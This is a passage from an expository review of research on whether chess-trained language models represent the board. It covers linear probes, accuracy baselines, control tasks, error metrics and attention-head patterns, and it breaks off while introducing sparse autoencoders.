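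A position written out by a model is hard to score because one wrong square may change many legal moves or none. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) compare the legal continuations from the predicted position with those from the true one. By this measure, even GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2024, reconstructed positions less well as the move sequences got longer. Harang and colleagues note that the scores depend on how the prompt is worded, so a model that scores badly may have trouble with the prompt as well as with the position.

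RAP avoids the wording problem by training the model on the question, but this makes the results harder to interpret because each letter gives the model part of the board state. At *p* = 15%, the largest training set contains over two million letters. The perfect score on starting squares therefore shows what a model can learn with this help, and a model trained on moves alone might locate pieces less well. The plain UCI model trained on 200,000 games provides better evidence about learning from moves alone. It made only one syntax error in 1,000 prompts, although its training games did not include the type of piece making an ordinary move.

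Correctly locating a piece also doesn't guarantee that the model will account for it when moving another. The RAP model with the perfect starting-square score still made 19 obstructed moves in 1,000. Some of the blocking pieces may have been pawns or enemy pieces, which the starting-square test did not cover.

Toshniwal found a larger gap of this kind outside chess, in a language model trained on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. A linear probe on such a model identified the contents of 75.0% of beakers. But when the model had to choose the next sentence from a list of 100, it picked one that was possible given the beakers' contents only 48% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. Toshniwal then adapted RAP by inserting a description of all the beakers before some of the sentences the model was learning to predict. The retrained model chose a possible sentence 74% of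 the time.

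## Training linear probes on the 64 squares

A set of linear probes reads all 64 squares at once from a single vector in the residual stream, whereas prompting gives an answer about one piece at a time. The probes also work on models whose training games had no added piece letters. Karvonen applied the method to chess in 2024, and two groups reported results on other models in 2026. The reported accuracies range from 95% to 99.6%, partly because the probes were trained differently.

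### One classifier for each square

For each square, Karvonen trains a classifier that gives a probability to each of the 13 possible contents:

*P* = softmax(*A W*)

Here *A* is the model's activation vector after a chosen layer, a row of 512 numbers. *W* is a table of weights with 512 rows and 13 columns, one column for each possibility. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z*ₖ is the score for possibility *k*, its probability is

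*P*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), summed over all 13 possibilities *j*

Each square needs 512 × 13 = 6,656 weights, so a whole board needs 425,984. Karvonen trains one set for White's turns and another for Black's, which makes 851,968 weights per layer. Probes for all eight layers of the smaller model have 6.8 million weights, over a quarter as many as the model itself. Linear probes were chosen for their simplicity, and even with this many weights, each score is only a weighted sum of 512 numbers.

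As an example with invented numbers, suppose the activation vector is (2, −1, 1), with three entries instead of 512, and the square f3 has only three possible states.

| Contents of f3 | Weights (invented) | Score | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 4.2% | −3.17 |
| White knight | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 84.4% | −0.17 |
| Black pawn | 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 11.4% | −2.17 |

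The knight's score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.5 = 3, and the probe answers "white knight".

The training penalty is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability of the square's true contents. The penalty is 0.17 if f3 holds a white knight and 2.17 if it holds a black pawn. Training then shifts each column of weights along the activation vector, in proportion to how far its probability was from the right answer. With a white knight on f3, the knight column gains 0.156 × (2, −1, 1), the pawn column loses 0.114 × (2, −1, 1) and the empty column loses 0.042 × (2, −1, 1), all multiplied by a small learning rate. The optimiser Karvonen used also rescales these steps. The model's own weights stay fixed, so this is a frozen probe.

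### Preparing the games

Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, makes the procedure fairly easy to repeat:

1. Take a file of Lichess games and put a semicolon at the start of each one, because the model saw that marker before every game in training. Discard games shorter than 365 characters, which is about half of them, and cut the rest to that length. Then discard the games with the fewest moves, and split the remainder equally into training and test games.
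2. Replay each game in a chess program and record every position as 64 numbers. An empty square is 0, White's pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king are 1 to 6, and Black's are −1 to −6.
3. Run the model over each game and save the residual-stream vector after the chosen layer, at the chosen characters.
4. Train the probes with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. Karvonen made five passes through 10,000 games.
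5. Test the probes on another 10,000 games. Neither set of games should be in the model's training data.

Training the probes on the 8-layer model takes about ten minutes on an inexpensive graphics card. Cutting every game to 365 characters is convenient, but it removes the positions after around turn 33, because one turn takes about 11 characters. Leaving out the opening seems to matter less. In the earlier blog post, Karvonen reports that omitting the first five moves did not change the accuracy.

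### Where to read the vector

A character model produces a vector at every character, and most of them fall in the middle of a move. Karvonen reads White's turns at the period after each move number. Take this record:

`;1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.`

At the last period, the model has processed four moves and is about to predict the first character of White's third move, so the correct labels describe the position after Nc6. For Black's turns, Karvonen uses the space before Black's move.

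UCI notation has no move numbers. Balogh and Jelasity probe the last token of each move, which is "e4" in "e2e4" and "q" in the promotion "e7e8q". They reason that a model can update its board only once it has the whole move. A separate program has to mark these tokens, since "e4" can also be the start of a move.

Davis and colleagues save vectors at the last five tokens of each game. They divide play into five phases: White's starting square, White's ending square, Black's starting square, Black's ending square, and promotions by either player. They train a separate probe for each phase, square, and layer. Because games vary in length, the final tokens come from many different move numbers, but hardly any come from openings. The probes are therefore trained mostly on the kind of late position that Karvonen's preparation removes.

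### Labelling pieces by owner or by colour

In Othello, linear probes classified the squares accurately only when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Karvonen found something similar in chess. A probe trained on every move, with pieces labelled white or black, reached 86% accuracy, while probes trained only on one player's turns reached 98% or more.

As in Othello, the likely reason is that a linear probe can't combine a piece's owner with whose turn it is. Using two probes, one for each player's turns, avoids this problem. "Mine" always means white at a period, where it is White's turn, and black at the space before Black's move, so the code can use the same white and black labels for both probes.

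High accuracy on White's turns alone is no evidence for a mine/yours encoding, because on those turns the mine/yours labels are identical to the White/Black labels. The evidence is that accuracy falls to 86% when one probe covers both players. A stricter test would swap the labels after every move and train a single probe on all turns, which is how the same code handles Othello. If that probe did well, the model would have to use the same directions for White's pieces on White's turns as for Black's pieces on Black's turns. Karvonen suspects the model does this, because it could then use the same procedure to choose moves for either player.

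Both 2026 studies use white and black labels. Davis and colleagues argue that White and Black follow very different strategies in chess, unlike in Othello. However, their results can't show whether these labels work better than "mine" and "yours", because four of their five phases each belong to one player. Within each of those phases, "white" always means "mine" or always means "yours".

Balogh and Jelasity train one probe for both players' turns, and on Lichess games it reaches 97.0%, compared with Karvonen's 86%. Their model may represent piece colour independently of whose turn it is. But the two models also differ in size and notation, and the probes read different layers, so it is hard to say what explains the gap. Colour is also easier to guess in chess than in Othello, since a pawn on e2 is almost certainly White's.

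### Choosing a layer

Researchers can't know in advance which layer is best, so they usually train probes after every layer and compare them. The table gives accuracies for two models. Karvonen's figures are the values the code's automated test expects after a short training run, so they are slightly lower than the published results. Davis and colleagues trained their probes fully.

| Layer | Karvonen, 8-layer model | Davis and colleagues, 12-layer model |
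|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 82% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 92% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 93% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 95% |
| 7 | 97.8% | 95% |
| 8 | 96.1% | 95% |
| 9 | – | 94% |
| 10 | – | 93% |
| 11 | – | 93% |
| 12 | – | 94% |

In Karvonen's model, probe accuracy improves most between layers 4 and 6. In the other model, it improves more gradually. In both, accuracy has fallen from its peak by the last layer. Karvonen's 16-layer model doesn't reach a comparable accuracy until layer 12. Othello-GPT reaches it sooner. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), mine/yours probes exceed 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth of its eight layers.

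Karvonen's code numbers layers from zero, so the saved probe for "layer 5" is the one described in the paper as layer 6.

### Karvonen's results

The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on Karvonen's 16-layer model and 99.1% on the 8-layer model. The blog post reports 99.2% for the 16-layer model trained on Stockfish games.

An accuracy of 99.6% means an average of about 0.26 wrong squares per board. Since a flawed board has at least one wrong square, at least 74% of boards must be entirely correct. At 99.1%, the average is 0.58 wrong squares, and the minimum share of entirely correct boards falls to 42%. The true shares are probably higher because errors tend to come in pairs. Probes that put a rook on the wrong square usually get its real square wrong too. Each of the 64 classifiers predicts its square separately, with no check for consistency, so the predicted board can contain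 two black kings or none.

Square accuracy can hide trouble with rare pieces. At least half the squares are always empty, and probes on untrained networks already score about 75%. Karvonen therefore also reports an F1 score for each piece, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the probe's "rook" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual rooks that it finds. The score is

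F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it is high only if both are high. These are the scores at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one:

| Piece | 8 layers, mine | 8 layers, opponent's | 16 layers, mine | 16 layers, opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.986 |
| Rook | 0.986 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
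| Bishop | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Knight | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pawn | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Empty squares score 0.993 and 0.997. The probes don't read any piece badly, so the high accuracy doesn't come only from empty squares. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the probes do better on the pieces of the player to move. This may be because the model is about to move one of those pieces and needs to locate them precisely. It could also be because the opponent has just moved, so any square the model has not yet updated probably involves an opponent's piece.

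Karvonen used the same technique, with two classes instead of 13, to tell strong players from weak ones.

### The 2026 results

| | Karvonen | Balogh and Jelasity | Davis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | PGN, by character | UCI | UCI |
| Where they read | Period or space before a move | Last token of each move | Last five tokens of each game |
| Separate probes | Two, by player to move | None | Five, by phase |
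| Layer | Best of all layers | Last | Best of all layers |
| Games for training probes | 10,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Passes through them | 5 | 1 | 15 or 20 |
| Square accuracy, Lichess games | 99.6% | 97.0% | 95% |

Davis and colleagues report 15 passes over the training data in their main text but 20 in their appendix. Training all their probes took about eight hours on a laptop graphics card.

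Balogh and Jelasity describe their accuracies as comparable to Karvonen's and in some cases better, but this is true only of their joint probes. Those probes score between 99.8% and 100.0% on the four larger datasets. With only 500,000 games, they score between 97.9% and 98.8%, below both of Karvonen's figures. Joint probes also test something different, because their error helps to train the model. They show that a model can represent the board linearly when its training rewards it for doing so.

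Their frozen probes are the fair comparison with Karvonen's, and all of them score lower. Their accuracy ranges from 82.4% for a model trained on 500,000 random games to 97.3% for the Lichess model trained on the uniform objective. The ordinary next-token Lichess model scores 97.0%, which is about 1.9 wrong squares per board, compared with 0.26 at Karvonen's 99.6%.

Some of this gap probably comes from how Balogh and Jelasity trained and placed their probes. They read the last layer, which in Karvonen's 8-layer model scores two points below the best one. They use one probe for both players' turns. They also train each probe for only about 860 updates, since the Lichess games in their dataset average 70 moves and 50,000 games fill that many batches of 4,096 positions. In Karvonen's code, the expected accuracy at layer 6 is 98.1% after a short run on 5,000 games and 99.1% for the fully trained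 probe. A better probe might therefore exceed 97.0% accuracy on Balogh and Jelasity's models.

The 95% that Davis and colleagues report is more likely due to the positions they used than to their choice of layer or labels, since they tried every layer and mostly kept the two players' turns apart. By the end of a game, most surviving pieces have left their starting squares, so a probe can rely less on where pieces usually stand. Davis and colleagues also took some of their vectors from the middle of a move.

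### Colour plus type

A probe with 13 classes treats "white knight" and "black knight" as unrelated answers. Davis and colleagues tested whether the weights are related anyway. In a preprint from January 2026, they describe training two more probes on the same model, one that predicts only the colour on each square and one that predicts only the type of piece. They then compared the columns of weights and found that, for example,

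*W*(white knight) ≈ *W*(white) + *W*(knight)

If each piece's column were exactly the sum of a colour column and a type column, the difference between the white-knight and black-knight columns would equal the difference between the white-pawn and black-pawn columns. Two colour columns and six type columns would then be enough to produce all twelve.

They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when the lists are perpendicular. They compared each of the twelve piece columns with every possible sum of a colour column and a type column, and the correct sum always gave the highest similarity. They take this as further evidence that the model represents the board linearly.

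The ranking alone is weak evidence that colour and type add up inside the model, because a model with no separate representation of either could still rank the correct pair first. Suppose the model used twelve perpendicular directions, one per piece. The "white" column might then be the sum of the six white directions, and the "knight" column the sum of the two knight directions. Adding these columns counts the white-knight direction twice and six others once, so the similarity to the white-knight column is 2/√10, or about 0.63. Sums with the wrong colour or the wrong type give about 0.32, and sums with both wrong give 0. The argument for addition therefore depends on how close the similarities are to 1. The preprint shows them as shades in a chart and calls the approximation good.

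*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate linear probes can decode an Othello board but don't capture its structure, in which squares and colours are distinct concepts. Likewise, in chess, splitting a piece into colour and type still leaves open whether the weights for a knight on f3 have anything in common with those for a knight on g5.

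### Reading a heat map

Papers often show probe outputs as a heat map of the board for one kind of piece. In a map for the black king, each square is shaded by the log of the probability that its probe gives to "black king". Zero means certainty, −0.17 means 84%, −2 means about 14%, and −10 means less than one in 20,000.

Karvonen shows three maps side by side: the true position, the full range of log probabilities, and the log probabilities with every value below −2 raised to −2. In the worked example above, f3 would be −0.17 on the white-knight map and −2.17 on the black-pawn map. The clipped version would show −2.17 as −2, the same as a square at −10. The clipped map makes it easier to see where the probe places the pieces, while the full map better shows how low a probability it assigns to the other squares. Taking the most probable of the 13 answers on each square gives the whole board.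 In the blog post, this recovers all 64 squares of a position at move 12. The blog post's maps use the raw scores, before the softmax, so their shades are not directly comparable with those in the paper.

On the full map for the black king, White's side of the board has extremely low values, which Karvonen interprets as the model being very confident that the king is not there. But the map shows the probe's confidence, and the probe was trained on thousands of games in which the black king rarely leaves its own side. It could give those squares low values in almost any middlegame position, whatever the model has computed about the king. The bright square is more informative, particularly if it has followed the king through several moves.

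## Checking what a probe's accuracy shows

Much of a chess board is easy to guess. Most squares are empty for most of the game, and many pieces stay where they started. A probe can therefore classify most squares correctly even if the model does not represent the position. To interpret a probe's accuracy, researchers need to know how accurate guessing would be and how accurate the probe is on squares that are hard to guess.

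### Untrained models as a baseline

On a board with 20 pieces, a probe that always answers "empty" gets 44 of the 64 squares right, or 69%. With six pieces left, it gets 91%.

Karvonen measured a stronger baseline by training linear probes on copies of the chess models with random weights. The best of these probes scored 75.0% on the 8-layer network and 74.7% on the 16-layer one. An untrained network has not been trained on chess, but its vectors still vary with the position in the text, and its attention heads mix in some of the earlier characters. A probe can use this information to estimate how far the game has gone and which squares are usually occupied by then.

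The probe's accuracy is 99.6% on the trained 16-layer model, compared with 74.7% without training. Training therefore cuts the probe's errors by about 98%, from 25.3% of squares to 0.4%. The F1 scores for each piece show the difference more clearly. On the untrained networks, empty squares score 0.82, but bishops and knights score only about 0.5. Kings score highest among the pieces, at up to 0.68, probably because a king is often on its starting square or the square it castles to. On the trained models, every piece scores at least 0.97.

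An untrained network can also be too easy a baseline. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues got only 34% to 37% from linear probes on a random network. Calling every tile empty would do better, since about half are empty in an average position. The researchers therefore added a baseline that uses no network. It predicts the most common state of each tile at each move number in 60,000 training games, and it scored 61.8%. The same kind of baseline would be easy to compile for chess, and would show whether 75% is the best a probe can do by guessing.

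### Piece accuracy

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity account for empty squares by reporting a second score, piece accuracy, which covers only the squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts to hold one. If the score covered only occupied squares, wrongly predicting a piece on an empty square would not lower it.

Suppose a board has 20 pieces and the probe puts one rook on an empty square instead of its real one. The probe gets both squares wrong, so its square accuracy is 62/64, or 96.9%. Piece accuracy covers only the 20 occupied squares and the square where the probe put the rook. Of these 21 squares, 19 are right, so piece accuracy is 90.5%. With only six pieces on the board, the same mistake leaves square accuracy at 96.9% but gives a piece accuracy of 5/7, or 71.4%.

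Every error a probe makes involves a piece that it misses, invents or misidentifies. Piece accuracy therefore counts the same errors as square accuracy and only removes the credit for recognising empty squares. These are the results for the models trained to predict the next token:

| Training data | Frozen probe, square accuracy | Frozen probe, piece accuracy | Joint probe, piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
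| Random, 500,000 games | 84.2% | 60.1% | 95.5% |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8% | 78.6% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 100.0% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 90.1% | 74.7% | 96.8% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 96.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 97.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |

The frozen probe on the Lichess model falls from 97.0% to 91.8%, so it gets about one in twelve of the counted squares wrong. The models also differ more, with the best and worst frozen probes in the table 13 points apart in square accuracy and 32 points apart in piece accuracy.

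Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes, especially the frozen ones, were biased towards predicting "empty". The probes got steadily worse at identifying pieces as games went on, while square accuracy stayed high because more of the board was empty. An average over whole games hides this decline.

One possible remedy is to penalise errors on piece squares more heavily when training the probe. Balogh and Jelasity tried weights from 2 to 20, which slightly improved piece accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy. This suggests that the bias has more to do with the information available to the probe than with the balance of its training examples. If the last layer does not represent a rook's location linearly, a heavier penalty will mostly make the probe predict "rook" more often. The near-perfect accuracy of the jointly trained probes is consistent with this explanation, because joint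 training changes the model's activations as well as the probe.

### Pieces that have not moved

Piece accuracy still includes correct predictions for pieces that have never moved. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, 26 of the 32 pieces are on their starting squares. A probe that always predicted the starting position would get 52 of the 64 squares right, or 81%. A probe can do even better if its input indicates roughly how far the game has gone, since it can learn when each piece usually leaves its starting square.

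To remove this advantage, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, excluded empty squares and pieces on their initial squares when scoring a linear probe on Karvonen's chess model. The probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so it can locate pieces that have moved as well as those that haven't.

Another method did much worse on the same test. Karvonen and colleagues were mainly studying sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They looked for features that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision, then used those features to reconstruct boards from other games. After the model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board, this method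 scored 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were counted and 0.01 when they were excluded. Nearly all of its apparent success came from the token's position in the text.

Leaving out the starting squares does not remove every easy guess. For example, White's king is often on g1 after castling, and a white knight is often on f3. A linear probe on an untrained network gives some idea of how much these common placements help. Karvonen and colleagues report an F1 score for piece locations of 0.26 with that probe and 0.98 with a probe on the trained model. This gap is better evidence than the one between 75% and 99%, because the easiest squares no longer raise both scores.

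### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy could come from what it has learned itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this for language models. An ordinary task might be to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of those labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can only succeed by memorising which label goes with which word.

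They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

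The linear probe and the large non-linear probe are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the non-linear probe is far better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Small differences in accuracy between the layers of a chess model could likewise come from how easily a probe can identify the latest moves from each layer.

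A control task keeps the trained model but replaces the real labels with random ones, unlike an untrained baseline, which replaces the model. For chess, one could assign a random label to each combination of square and last move. However, the real contents of a square depend on the whole game, so this task would not be very similar to the original. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection to control tasks for language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

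Memorisation is less of a danger in chess than in language, where words recur constantly. A full sequence of moves rarely recurs after the opening, so a probe gains little from memorising its training games if the test games are new. The greater danger is that a non-linear probe computes part of the board from information about the moves. A control task doesn't measure that ability, so it can't replace using a linear probe or comparing the results with those from an untrained network.

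### How many boards are entirely correct

A single misplaced piece can make a legal move look illegal, so it matters how often a probe gets all 64 squares right. The earlier calculation for Karvonen's best probe put the minimum at 74.4%. For any square accuracy *a*, the guaranteed share of perfect boards is

1 − 64(1 − *a*)

A probe could reach the 99.2% per-square accuracy in Karvonen's earlier blog post with an error on slightly more than half of its boards, so that accuracy guarantees only that at least 48.8% of boards are entirely correct.

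The minimum is zero at accuracies of 63/64 (98.4%) and below, so it is uninformative for the 97.0% that Balogh and Jelasity report for Lichess games and the 95% that Davis and colleagues report.

At 99.6% accuracy per square, the minimum share of boards with every square classified correctly would rise to 87.2% if errors always came in pairs on the same board. If errors were independent across squares, the share would be about 77%. Neither Karvonen nor Balogh and Jelasity report the actual share. In Othello, Nanda and colleagues checked whole boards, looking for the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 tiles right.

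The closest chess measurements come from Walker and Lyons, who train networks directly to output the full game state after every move. The networks predict 75 labels, one for each square and 11 for the rest of the state. Walker and Lyons count a state as exact only if all 75 labels are right. The "minimum" column applies the calculation above to 75 labels.

| Transformer size | Test games | Labels correct | Minimum exact | Exact states | Games correct throughout |
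|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million parameters | Human | 95.83% | 0% | 26.69% | 0.02% |
| 8 million | Human | 99.45% | 59% | 74.44% | 11.91% |
| 18 million | Random | 99.05% | 29% | 59.45% | 1.79% |
| 37 million | Random | 99.33% | 50% | 72.93% | 4.87% |

Even with 99.45% of labels correct, about a quarter of the states contain an error. But errors tend to fall in the same states. If they were independent, the exact shares in the four rows would be about 4%, 66%, 49% and 60%, all lower than the measured shares. Karvonen's best probe therefore probably gets more than 77% of boards entirely right, although probes may make different kinds of errors from networks trained on the board.

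Very few games are correct from beginning to end, even when most individual states are. This is partly because the games are long. The human games average 69 moves and the random ones 328, counting each player's moves separately.

### What the 64 squares leave out

Even a probe that identifies every piece's position correctly leaves out part of the game state, because whether a player may castle or capture en passant also depends on earlier moves.

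Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for some of these properties on vectors taken after the sixth layer of the 8-layer model. They also tested properties that do follow from the board but involve several pieces. The table gives F1 scores:

| Property of the player to move | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Still has castling rights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Has a legal en passant capture | 0.96 | 0.00 |
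| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Has a piece pinned to the king | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The en passant score is lower than the castling score but is stronger evidence that the model has computed something. Castling rights are common early in a game and rare later, and the text marks castling with "O-O", so a probe on an untrained network already does well. The perfect score for check is also limited evidence of computation, because PGN writes a plus sign after a move that gives check, as in "Bb4+", and the model only has to carry that information forward by a few characters.

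A pinned piece can't leave its line without exposing its king. Despite the low score for pins, the model could represent them in a non-linear form or compute them in a later layer. Karvonen and colleagues say that finding out would take more experiments.

Karvonen's board probes don't test whether the model represents the side to move, because the researcher chooses the probes according to whose turn it is.

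### Counting errors by their consequences

Square accuracy counts every wrong square equally, but some errors matter much more than others. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang and colleagues give the example of a board that is correct except for a missing king. Its square accuracy is over 98%, but the position is illegal.

Comparing legal continuations from the predicted and true boards gives two scores. Precision, written *p*ₘ, is the chance that a sequence of *m* random legal moves from the predicted board is also legal from the true one. Recall, *r*ₘ, is the chance that such a sequence from the true board is also legal from the predicted one. For a single move, each score is the share of one board's legal moves that are also legal on the other.

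After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, White has 36 legal moves. Here is how three different errors would affect them:

| Error in the predicted board | Square accuracy | White's legal moves | Precision, one move | Recall, one move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's a7 pawn is missing | 98.4% | 36 | 100% | 100% |
| White's g2 pawn is missing | 98.4% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Black's f8 bishop is on b4 | 96.9% | 7 | 100% | 19% |

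Removing the a7 pawn doesn't change which moves White can play next. Removing the g2 pawn takes away that pawn's two moves and lets the bishop on f1 reach g2 and h3. Putting the black bishop on b4 gives check, which leaves White with seven legal moves. Longer sequences can reveal errors that a single move does not. For instance, the missing a7 pawn changes what Black can play on the following turn.

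Harang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 10,000 Lichess games cut to lengths between 5 and 50 moves. The average precision of its answers, measured with sequences of four moves, fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. They also compared the scores with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the predicted position's text into the true one. The two measures ranked positions similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but were almost unrelated for long games. Once a board contains many errors, the number of errors is a poor guide to which moves remain legal.

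Harang and colleagues designed these scores for models that can only be queried through text, but the same scores could be computed for a linear probe. The researcher would have to supply the side to move, castling rights and any en passant capture from the true game, and decide how to score a board with two white kings or none. The scores would measure how much the probe's errors matter under the rules of chess, but only a causal test could show whether those errors affect the model's moves.

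## Tracing how the layers work out the board

A probe can show which layer has the most readable board, but not how the earlier layers computed it. Researchers have only partly worked this out, and some of the most detailed findings come from models trained on Othello.

### Board first, move later

Probes for the board state are most accurate at layer 6 of Karvonen's 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model, and become less accurate in later layers. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects in the last layers. The evidence for this last step comes from a second set of probes, which classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 Elo. These probes were most accurate at the final layer, reaching 90.5% on the larger model, compared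 with 69.3% on an untrained copy.

However, the skill probes also improved with depth on the untrained networks, which Karvonen found peculiar. Part of the rise on the trained models may therefore be unrelated to choosing a move.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the board stays readable unless a later layer writes something that overlaps with the directions the probe uses. Later layers have to help predict the next character, so board accuracy may well fall because they write information about moves along those directions. This fits Karvonen's account, but the same fall could occur in a model whose later layers never read the board.

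Probe accuracy also peaks oddly late in the larger model. The 8-layer model finishes its board by layer 6, while the 16-layer model takes twice as many layers and ends up with a slightly more accurate board. The larger model could also finish by layer 6 and have ten layers left for choosing a move, but the training objective doesn't reward finishing early. Other models peak at different depths. Davis and colleagues' probes do best at layers 6 to 8 of 12. In the 2026 personal project *ChessGPT* (unrelated to the 2023 paper of that name), Gillin found a peak near layer 4 of 12 in a model trained on about 40,000 games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reads Othello-GPT's board after layer 5 of 8.

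Changing the board code after each layer in turn would test Karvonen's account. If later layers use the board to choose a move, a change should affect the move when made before the last of those layers, but have little effect when made after it. Another test is to decode the model's preferred move after every layer. If the model works out the board before choosing a move, it should clearly favour legal moves only once the board is accurate.

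In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) tried the decoding method on the 12-layer model of Toshniwal and colleagues. After each layer, they applied the matrix that normally converts the last layer's vector into a score for each token. In one example, the model had to predict the ending square for a bishop on c1. Its final prediction was e3, which already stood out in the decoded scores after layer 2. Across 1,000 games, the decoded scores at layer 9 had a median cosine similarity of 92% with the final ones. Early layers often yielded several plausible moves, but the model's top move typically emerged in the last three layers.

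The layers don't seem to complete the board before any move appears. But Davis and Sukthankar used only the first 20 tokens of each game, which is five moves by each player, and a model can guess many opening moves from memory without tracking the board. They also didn't study how the model represents the position, so their results don't show whether the board or the move appears first in that model.

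### From moves to squares

Except for castling, en passant captures and promotions, which need extra rules, a model could work out what a square holds by finding the last move that started or ended there. If the move started there, the square is empty, and if it ended there, the square holds the piece that moved. If there is no such move, the square still has its original contents.

PGN leaves out the square a piece moved from, and UCI leaves out which piece moved. If a knight goes from g1 to f3, then e5, then c6, a model trained on UCI has to trace it back through three moves to identify the piece on c6.

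A transformer can't directly keep a board and update it after every move, much as a person would or a recurrent network can. Each layer can only use what lower layers computed at earlier points in the text. If layer 6 completes the board after move 10, only layers 7 and above can use it at move 11, and layer 6 has to build the next board from less complete information.

*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025), a workshop paper, describes the mechanisms behind linear board representations as unknown and proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN computes the board state.

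*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* suggests a more specific mechanism for Othello, in which attention heads specialising in one player's moves copy the colour of each tile from earlier points in the game. Recent moves get more attention, so the copied colour is roughly the one the tile had when it last flipped. The model then only has to add the new disc and flip the discs it encloses. The board decoded from each layer was very accurate up to some point in the game and got worse after that.

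The same measurement would be useful for chess. If extra layers let a model keep track of longer games, the layer where probes read the board most accurately should be deeper in the model as a game goes on. The layer profiles from Karvonen and from Davis and colleagues average over positions from different stages of the game, so they would not show such a shift.

### Attention heads that sort the moves

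Davis and Sukthankar also examined where each attention head in Toshniwal and colleagues' model looks. The model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. They averaged each head's attention over the 1,000 games and found that many heads follow regular patterns. The four most common were:

| Pattern | What the head attends to | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Big checkers | Whole earlier moves by one player | 20 |
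| Columns | One part of earlier moves, either starting or ending squares | 7 |
| Window pane | One part of earlier moves, but only at one stage of choosing a move; otherwise everything about equally | 7 |
| Checkers | Earlier starting squares when choosing a starting square, and earlier ending squares when choosing an ending square | 3 |

Of these 37 heads, 32 are in the first seven layers. Among the other heads, one in layer 3 attends only to the starting square just given when the model is choosing an ending square. Three in the last layer spread their attention widely, which Davis and Sukthankar take as a sign that these heads depend on the particular position. Many of the rest combine several patterns.

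The big-checkers heads may help to explain the mine/yours encoding. Each head picks out the moves of either the player to move or the opponent. The information it passes on is already sorted by owner, so later layers would not need to combine a piece's colour with whose turn it is. The heads can sort moves this way by counting tokens, because every move without a promotion takes exactly two.

These patterns show which moves a head attends to, but not what information it takes from them. Averaging also hides how a head's behavior varies between positions, and much of the piece tracking probably depends on that variation. Davis and Sukthankar didn't test whether disabling heads makes the model lose track of the board. They describe their evidence on the function of the last five layers as inconclusive, and suggest that these layers may be involved in long-term strategy.

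### Looking for board features without labels

Probes can only find properties that a researcher has labelled. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned in the previous section don't need labels. An SAE rewrites an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

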